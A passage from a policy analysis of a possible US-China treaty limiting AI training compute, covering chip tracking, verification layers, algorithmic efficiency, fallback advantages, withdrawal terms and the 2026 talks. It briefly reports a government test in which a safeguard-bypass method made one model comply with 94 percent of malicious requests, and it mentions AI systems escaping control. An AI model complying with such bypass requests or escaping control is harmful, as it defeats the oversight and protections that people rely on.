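Neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept such terms, so Scher and colleagues sketch one possible route to them:

1. The two governments issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin sharing information about hardware.
2. They set up secure lines of communication, make confidential disclosures every year, and notify each other before major training runs.
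3. They negotiate the limits and test the methods of inspection.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to solve the safety problems.
6. They build superintelligence carefully.

This order lets both sides practice checking each other before either has to stop training. But Scher and colleagues warn that registering chips in phases might give states more opportunities to hide some, and several years of talks would give them even more.

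### Limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Only four set limits on compute: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The other four, including the reports by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, cover verification methods and leave the limits open. Koopmanschap and Barten give the limits as follows.

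| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed prohibited above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
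| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at standard precision, so the two prohibited speeds correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A speed limit restricts how quickly anyone could exceed the limit on total compute.

The prohibited totals differ by a factor of 1,000, which greatly changes how long inspectors would have to find a hidden cluster. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours but would need about three years to reach 10²⁷. A high limit allows more useful models, and only a very large facility could break it quickly, but a low limit leaves more margin in case models become dangerous sooner than expected.

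### Finding the chips

Inspectors need to know where chips are to monitor them. New chips are fairly easy to track because they come from a small number of factories, but chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

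Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch looked only for large facilities and located ones that hold about 15 percent of the chips. Governments could locate more of them by requiring owners to declare their chips and checking the declarations against sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis shows that the signs of a data center become fainter as the site gets smaller.

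| H100s at a hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outside observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | A very large site that draws about 100 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling equipment too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 4 months | Nothing distinctive, since the equipment fits in a 12-meter container |

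Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. In his sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller sites. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more. But a site that a state tried to hide would be harder to find than these data centers, whose owners had no reason to conceal them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, any of which could break the MIRI limit in about a day.

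In the MIRI draft's timetable, Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They expect the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 to last until the second year, although the treaty text gives governments only 120 days to bring them all in. The longer period seems more realistic, so a government might miss the deadline and be in breach without having hidden anything.

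Scher and Thiergart would rely less on searching for secret data centers, which they think are probably too easy to hide unless they contain more than about 50,000 chips. They would track chips from the factory instead. This works well for new chips but does not recover those that have already disappeared.

A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to be let in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch tried to rule out a similar veto in 1946. The MIRI draft partly compensates by protecting whistleblowers and allowing both countries to run their own intelligence operations. Vetoing an inspection would also raise suspicion, though that is weaker evidence than the results of a search.

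### Inspecting declared data centers

Once a government has declared a data center, inspectors can count the chips, return to check a random sample, and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically possible today. The obstacle is political, since governments would have to admit foreign inspectors and perhaps let them stay on site.

Chips that reported their location would make some of these visits unnecessary. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the delay would show its maximum distance from each server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would identify itself with a secret cryptographic key. A state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be in a declared data center while using it somewhere else.

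In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions of such chips were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on controls built into chips and expected good ones to take another two to five years. A secure device attached to existing chips might be ready sooner, but inspectors would first have to find the chips and get access to them.

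### Checking what known chips are doing

A declared data center may still be training a prohibited model. One way to check is to account for its chip-hours. The operator declares what its chips were used for, and inspectors verify the declarations and add up the hours. The data center passes if the unexplained hours are too few to train a prohibited model.

A low limit makes this hard. At the speed assumed earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of them. With 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for more than 99.6 percent.

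Baker and colleagues designed their methods for much larger violations, in which a developer uses thousands of chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform nearly 40 times as many operations as the MIRI limit allows. Smaller violations require more precise methods because they are easier to mistake for measurement error.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat.

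| Layer | How it works | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they have run for later analysis | No; existing chips may be too insecure |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | No, but engineers could add some versions to existing chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, which must match the declared work | No, but engineers could add them to existing data centers |
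| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Yes, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Largely, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Yes, but other countries may not trust the findings |

Inspectors can also test a declaration by rerunning a sample of the declared calculation with the same code and data and comparing the results. For this they need computers that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

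Slowing the connections between chips is simpler. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model (inference) exchange much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside it. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

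Slow connections between these groups would make it very inefficient to train one model on thousands of chips. However, a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, though it would need 250 years to reach 10²⁷. Slow connections would therefore do much to enforce the limits that Miotti and Aguirre propose, but enforcing the MIRI limit would require much smaller groups or another check on each group.

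If no method gives enough assurance, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch off the chips and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable. It needs no new technology, but the owners would lose all the legitimate work the chips could have done.

### Protecting secrets during the checks

The trade-off between transparency and security that affected earlier treaties is acute for AI, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may see code and training data only under supervision, with a log of what they open, and may not take storage devices or data out of the building. Sensitive sites, such as military data centers, could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might find such exceptions unfair.

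The Technical Body would also have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A developer in a third country that wanted to train a model for more than a week on 16 H100s would therefore have to reveal its methods to the two leading AI powers. The draft offers such countries access to chips in return, but some might consider this a lot to give up.

Better technology could reduce how much inspectors see. They could run their tests in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so that neither side sees the other's data. Nvidia already sells a version of this called Confidential Computing, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They note that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely heavily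 on human inspectors, and its members would have to accept a greater risk to their secrets than if they waited.

### How a fixed limit weakens

The 1946 plan relied on control of uranium in much the way that these proposals rely on control of chips, but the amount of uranium in a bomb did not fall by two thirds every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability does fall that fast, because algorithms improve. If a treaty allows C operations, then after t years a developer can do as much with them as it could originally have done with

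C × 3ᵗ

At a threefold efficiency gain per year, a given amount of compute can do after four years what would have taken 81 times as much at the start (3⁴ = 81). The table applies this to the MIRI limit.

| Years since the start | 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of | Compute needed to match an original run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time that takes on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
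| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 days |

After four years, a developer could legally train models well beyond what the negotiators meant to allow. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could also produce in nine days what had originally taken it two years. Progress may also come in jumps. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of improvement at once. More efficient chips would add to the problem by fitting the same computing power into smaller buildings.

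Scher and colleagues partly address algorithmic progress by setting the limit low. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A government that thought models became dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms would have no margin if it set the limit there, but a limit of 10²⁴ would give it about six years before models trained within the limit became dangerous.

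They also expect the restrictions on research to slow algorithmic improvement. If algorithms improved threefold every two years instead of every year, then after four years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that takes 9 times as much compute today, rather than 81 times. Nobody knows whether a ban would slow improvement that much, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the size of the effect to future research.

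The Technical Body could lower the limits as algorithms improved. It would test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see how capable they had become. Its head could impose a new limit immediately for 30 days, but keeping it longer would require the Executive Council's agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this approach would fail to find hidden chips under a lower limit, though tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would remain feasible at greater expense. If the limit fell by a factor of 81, a cluster of about 120 H100s could exceed it as quickly as 10,000 could exceed the original. Satellites might spot the larger cluster, but the smaller one would need little more space than a shipping container. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, but they do not think governments should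 monitor those computers even if they could.

A limit on training also leaves people free to get more out of models they already have, for example by writing better instructions or letting a model work on a problem for longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge early signs that such methods were making training compute less important. Existing models might also help discover better algorithms, though in August 2025 they thought models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence this way. Once models can do so, inspectors would have to check what people use them for, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

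## Who would be ahead if an AI agreement failed

A limit on training compute restricts what developers may do with their chips but takes away almost nothing they own. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and China would each still have their chips, buildings, models and engineers. Each side's fallback position would depend on how its resources compared with the other's and how soon it could use them again.

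The United States is the leader and China the follower. Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of China's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, estimates the lead at several months or more and calls such estimates uncertain. These figures apply to a race in which both countries train as much as they can. After a few years under a limit, the gap could be much smaller or much larger, because the limit would affect each asset differently.

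| Asset | What a limit like the MIRI draft's does to the American lead | How soon a country could use the asset |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Preserves it, and may let it grow | Within hours or days |
| Chip factories | Preserves it at first, but gives China time to catch up | At once, if they are still running |
| Data centers and power | Preserves it for existing sites | At once, or 4 to 12 months for new sites |
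| Stored model weights | Freezes it, then shrinks it over several years | The same day |
| Unpublished algorithms | Freezes it if research stops, but inspection shrinks it | At once, though untested in large runs |
| Staff | Probably shrinks it | Weeks or months |

### Chips and chip factories

The American lead is largest in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that the Chinese firm Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which add to the American lead, and the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad, which reduce it. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls.

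The MIRI draft would preserve the United States' lead over China in chips because owners would keep the chips they have. They could start a large training run almost as soon as the agreement ended. The lead might grow during the agreement, since monitored factories could keep producing chips. To shrink it, the parties would have to destroy American chips or supply China with more.

The chip factories provide a weaker fallback. Chips become outdated within several years, so a country leaving a five-year agreement would rely mostly on chips made during the agreement. The best chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. If a conflict stopped production there, the United States would keep the chips it had but could not quickly replace them.

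China would also have time to improve its own factories. According to Anthropic, it cannot yet mass-produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and it lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 20 November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A five-year agreement would not let China catch up if it is ten years behind, but might outlast the American lead if the gap is four years.

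### Data centers and power

A country with chips but nowhere to run them would be months behind. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data center, which uses about as much power as a large power station produces, would take 12 months. Developers have completed one frontier facility in around four months.

Existing data centers would keep running old models, so a training limit would not make them decay. Anthropic lists abundant, cheap energy among China's strengths, so China may be better placed to add new data centers. It could lawfully put up buildings and power lines during the agreement and install chips later. This would help only if China could get the chips, and in the meantime it might look like China was preparing to leave the agreement.

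### Stored models

Model weights are files, so a government could put a stored model to new uses on the day the agreement ended. The best American model at the time of signing would also remain better than any new model China could lawfully train, at least for a while.

Suppose training that model took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a lawfully trained model could match it after about six years under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four years under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

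Chinese developers could get there sooner through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier partly by doing this on a large scale, against the wishes of the American companies whose models they copy. A distillation run below the limit would be legal unless the agreement specifically prohibited it. Spies could also steal the stronger model's weights.

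### Unpublished algorithms and staff

Companies' secret training methods are the nearest equivalent to the industrial know-how of 1946. A ban on research would freeze the lead in these methods, but inspection would shrink it, because the MIRI draft would let both governments learn the methods used in any training run that needed approval.

Anthropic argues that a lead in chips produces a lead in algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A training limit would weaken that connection by keeping most experiments small. The connection would return if the agreement collapsed, and American companies could again run far more experiments than Chinese companies. Old models might help the American companies by writing code and planning tests.

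Nobody outside a company can measure how good its secret methods are, and the company may not know what its rivals have discovered. A government would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on a lead in secret methods. The consultants of 1946 made a similar judgment when they based the American fallback position on material things.

A lead in staff is hard to preserve. Researchers barred from their old work will retire, change fields or move abroad, and those who stay will lose practice. Under the 1963 test ban, underground testing kept weapons scientists employed. Safety research and small training runs might do the same for AI researchers, but in both countries. Anthropic describes China's talent as "world-class", so China does not start far behind in staff.

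### How much time a lead in chips would buy

Suppose that after the agreement collapses, the United States could use 1.1 million H100s in a single training run and China could use 100,000, matching the 11-to-1 ratio. The chips run at the same speed as in the earlier examples.

| Size of the run | United States finishes in | China finishes in | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 hours | 28 hours | 1 day |
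| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 day | 12 days | 11 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 11 days | 117 days | 3.5 months |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 months | 3.2 years | 2.9 years |

The same chips could therefore give the United States a lead of days or of years, depending on how large a training run it takes to gain a decisive advantage. If 10²⁶ FLOP were enough, the lead would be much shorter than the seven months Finke assumes it is today. If it took 10²⁸, China would have little chance of reaching that point first.

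In practice the gap would differ from these numbers. American companies compete with one another and might not pool their chips, whereas the Chinese government might force its companies to pool theirs. Better algorithms could also offset a shortage of chips. But the numbers show why the two governments could disagree about the same agreement even if they knew exactly how many chips each side had.

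### Where the chips would be

The American chips would stay on American soil, as the atomic plants would have under the 1946 plan. The MIRI draft would leave the United States in a stronger position than that plan in one respect, because American companies would still own the chips and the government would only have to expel the inspectors.

If the United States expelled inspectors, China would notice immediately, but it would get far less than the year of warning that the consultants expected after the seizure of an atomic plant. With 1.1 million H100s, the United States would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 minutes and 10²⁷ in 11 days. If China expelled inspectors instead, the United States would have almost four months before China reached 10²⁷.

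An AI agreement could copy the 1946 plan's eventual balance of plants by dividing the 1.2 million chips equally. Each country could then reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 19 days. But the United States would have to give its rival half a million chips, which it could not get back if the agreement failed a week later. Keeping the chips where they are would protect the United States but leave its rival exposed for as long as the agreement lasts.

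Sites in third countries would be a compromise, but ownership would matter there as well as location. Chinese companies already rent American chips in foreign data centers, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop this. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. China would probably lose access to rented chips on the first day of a crisis, because the owner could cut it off without moving them. The risk for an American company with chips in Malaysia is that the Malaysian government could seize the building.

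### Finke's terms for ending an agreement

Finke looks at how an agreement to limit AI should end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed it, that it limits training compute, and that some other countries with a modest ability to develop AI have stayed out. He recommends that

- the agreement last for five years
- a new organization use that time to propose relaxation conditions, which are tests that would loosen or end the limits once someone met them
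- the parties either extend the agreement by two years or end it if they cannot agree on the conditions in time
- any party be able to withdraw on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events

The conditions would have to deal with catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption, and AI systems that escape control. Finke does not choose specific conditions because there is no agreement yet on what would make further development safe. He considers several kinds, including approval by a council of experts, a period without serious AI incidents, and the creation of a single international AI project.

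Some of these tests would let one side keep the limits in place. Finke warns that someone who didn't want the limits relaxed could deliberately cause incidents. He also notes that if a particular country had to join the international project before the limits ended, that country would have considerable influence over whether they ended at all. A follower might like this, because the leader could not use its extra chips until the follower agreed.

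How the limits end also affects the follower. Small increases with pauses between them would expose it much less than abolishing the limits at once. Finke imagines raising them gradually. In the example with 1.2 million chips, an increase to 10²⁶ FLOP would give the United States a lead of 11 days, and China could catch up before the next increase. If the parties instead abolished the limit and both started runs of 10²⁸ FLOP, China would be almost three years behind.

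The five-year term has the opposite effect. If the parties disagreed about the relaxation conditions in the fifth year, any of them could refuse an extension. The party with the best fallback position would have the least to fear from refusing, so it could demand conditions that suited it. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to expire would spend its last years preparing to expand. He suggests that moving to the next phase might require approval from only some of the parties. This would prevent one party from blocking relaxation, but it would worry a follower whose approval was not required.

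### Whom does four months' notice protect?

Finke bases the notice period on the case where a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest construction so far took around four months, so he recommends four months' notice. This would let the parties leave before the newcomer could start training, giving them time to stay ahead of it.

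Finke assumes a high limit on a single run, about as much compute as one American data center contributes to a frontier model today. A four-month period would be far too long for the MIRI limit, which a newcomer with 1,000 H100s could exceed in 12 days. Finke recognizes that the period would have to be shorter if smaller data centers mattered. If no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

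The four-month notice period does not protect China against an American withdrawal, because both countries would have to obey the limit until it ended. The United States would then reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 11 days and China in 117, just as they would have without any notice. Doubling the notice period would only postpone both dates.

China could narrow the gap by getting more chips during the notice period. But if it doubled its 100,000 chips every year and the United States added none, it would still need about three and a half years to reach 1.1 million. Even the two years' notice in the Washington Naval Treaty would be too short. China could take other steps in four months, such as strengthening its defenses against cyberattacks or persuading other governments to put pressure on Washington, but it could not catch up.

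The United States would benefit more from a Chinese notice, because it would have four months to prepare and would still finish first by a wide margin. The clause therefore protects the leader and does little for the follower, even though the notice period is the same for everyone.

One remedy would be to release the other parties from the limit as soon as one gives notice. If the United States announced its withdrawal, China could start training that day and reach 10²⁷ FLOP on day 117. The United States could not start until day 120 and would finish around day 131. This would give American leaders a reason to stay. But China might welcome the notice or even try to provoke it, and the rule would permit the dangerous training that the agreement was meant to prevent. It would also fail at 10²⁸ FLOP, because China would have completed only a tenth of its run by the time the United States started.

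### Keeping the lead and bargaining from it

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It recommends stricter export controls, action against distillation, and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It gives three main reasons:

- the country that builds the best systems will shape the rules for using them, and the Chinese Communist Party would use them for repression and military power
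- companies in a close race are more likely to release models without careful testing
- talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed if the United States has "a large capabilities advantage"

Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, since export controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

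The claim about talks is harder to support. The Soviet Union did not agree in 1946 despite the American monopoly, and in the two-party model a large retained advantage makes the follower less willing to sign. But a small lead can also prevent agreement. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. If he is right, a lead of two years might make China more interested in a bargain than a lead of seven months does. Stafford and Trager's finding that cooperation works only at intermediate gaps would fit both cases, but their model does not show how long an intermediate gap is in months.

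Anthropic's recommendations also do not include a limit on training. Finke reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the head of Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would favor slower development, but both doubted whether an international agreement was feasible.

Keeping the lead is close to official American policy. Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. President Trump has allowed China to buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, under license. He also suggested China might be able to buy the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the best. This resembles Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader hands over its older discoveries and the other side stops its own research in return, but Trump has not asked China to stop.

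### Giving up the lead

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead in AI. They think a superintelligence built before anyone knows how to control it could kill everyone, including its builders, so building it seven months before China would be worth very little.

Their plan may cede less than they say. It would stop American companies from training models better than China's but leave American chips in American data centers. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably reply that the United States was suspending its lead and could regain it in two weeks.

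The National Institute for Public Policy opposes an AI treaty because it expects China to cheat. How dangerous cheating would be depends partly on the limit. A secret Chinese site with 10,000 H100s could break the MIRI limit in about a day, but it would need years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. American companies could reach that level in 11 days if their government discovered the site and left the agreement. This retained advantage would make a low-level violation much less useful to China, provided the United States was willing to act, which the institute doubts.

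Refusing a treaty also has a drawback that this objection tends to leave out, which is that China could then train on all its chips in the open without having to cheat. A treaty would be worse for the United States only if it stopped American training while letting China do more, in secret or otherwise, than China could have done in an open race.

### Letting each side stop the other's chips

Finke mentions a more ambitious arrangement, in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure. A data center would keep working only as long as every party supplied its key. Any government could then stop the others' data centers by withholding its key.

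Under this arrangement, China could switch off American data centers, including those running ordinary business software, if the United States expelled China's inspectors. The United States could switch off China's data centers too, but it would lose more if both did so, because it has more chips. That would offset some of the advantage of having those chips on American soil.

The keys might only delay the race. Suppose engineers in each country needed six months to get around the locks. The United States would then reach 10²⁷ FLOP after about six and a half months and China after ten. The gap would still be 3.5 months, but both governments would have had half a year to negotiate. If American engineers had designed the chips and could unlock them in a week, the arrangement would be worse for China than having no keys.

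Each government would also give a rival the power to damage its economy in a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan. Secure locks of this kind do not exist yet, and Finke assumes an agreement would have to do without them. He thinks great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### What Chinese officials and commentators want

Chinese leaders have spoken more about preventing accidents than about limiting training. President Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI risks and ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), which relied on the state news agency Xinhua.

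Beijing objects to the way the United States maintains its lead. After the November rule on foreign data centers, the Chinese commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. He Weiwen, a researcher at the Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that Washington had to deal with "the negative factors it has introduced". Beijing wants the export controls lifted now, so it would probably not accept an agreement that kept them as part of the American fallback position.

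Some Chinese statements also suggest that the American lead looks large from China. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cloud executive who said that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. After Anthropic released a model that was very good at finding software vulnerabilities, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic chose these quotations to support its case for export controls, so they may not be typical.

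In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) listed three subjects for the November talks, citing people close to the Chinese negotiators. The two sides would discuss how to classify AI risks, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. The account argued that incident reporting "cannot stop at a verbal agreement" and that a government that failed to report should face consequences. This demand for enforcement applies to accidents, not to the size of training runs.

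### Where the talks stand

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

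The United States and China could not agree on a name for their AI dialogue. The White House text in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Because "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, an American reference to superintelligence in these documents does not mean that the two governments are discussing a ban on it.

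The incident channel could help each side tell an accident from an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The channel would do little to detect a secret training run, because it depends on governments reporting on themselves.

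On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules could make both countries' models safer without changing which country was ahead.

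After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this understanding. Trump also said there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A treaty limiting training would be hard to reconcile with that position.

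The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day or agreed on anything.

Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, published a joint paper on verification. They describe three approaches that could work together, based on oversight, proof, and infrastructure. They argue that verification "could expand the scope for cooperation", but acknowledge that the methods differ in maturity and that the two countries would need more research and testing to find arrangements both could accept.

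In early December, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" and was willing to bargain. But he said it insisted on a favorable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A training limit that left the United States with 11 times as many chips as China might satisfy that condition, but Beijing might refuse it for the same reason.
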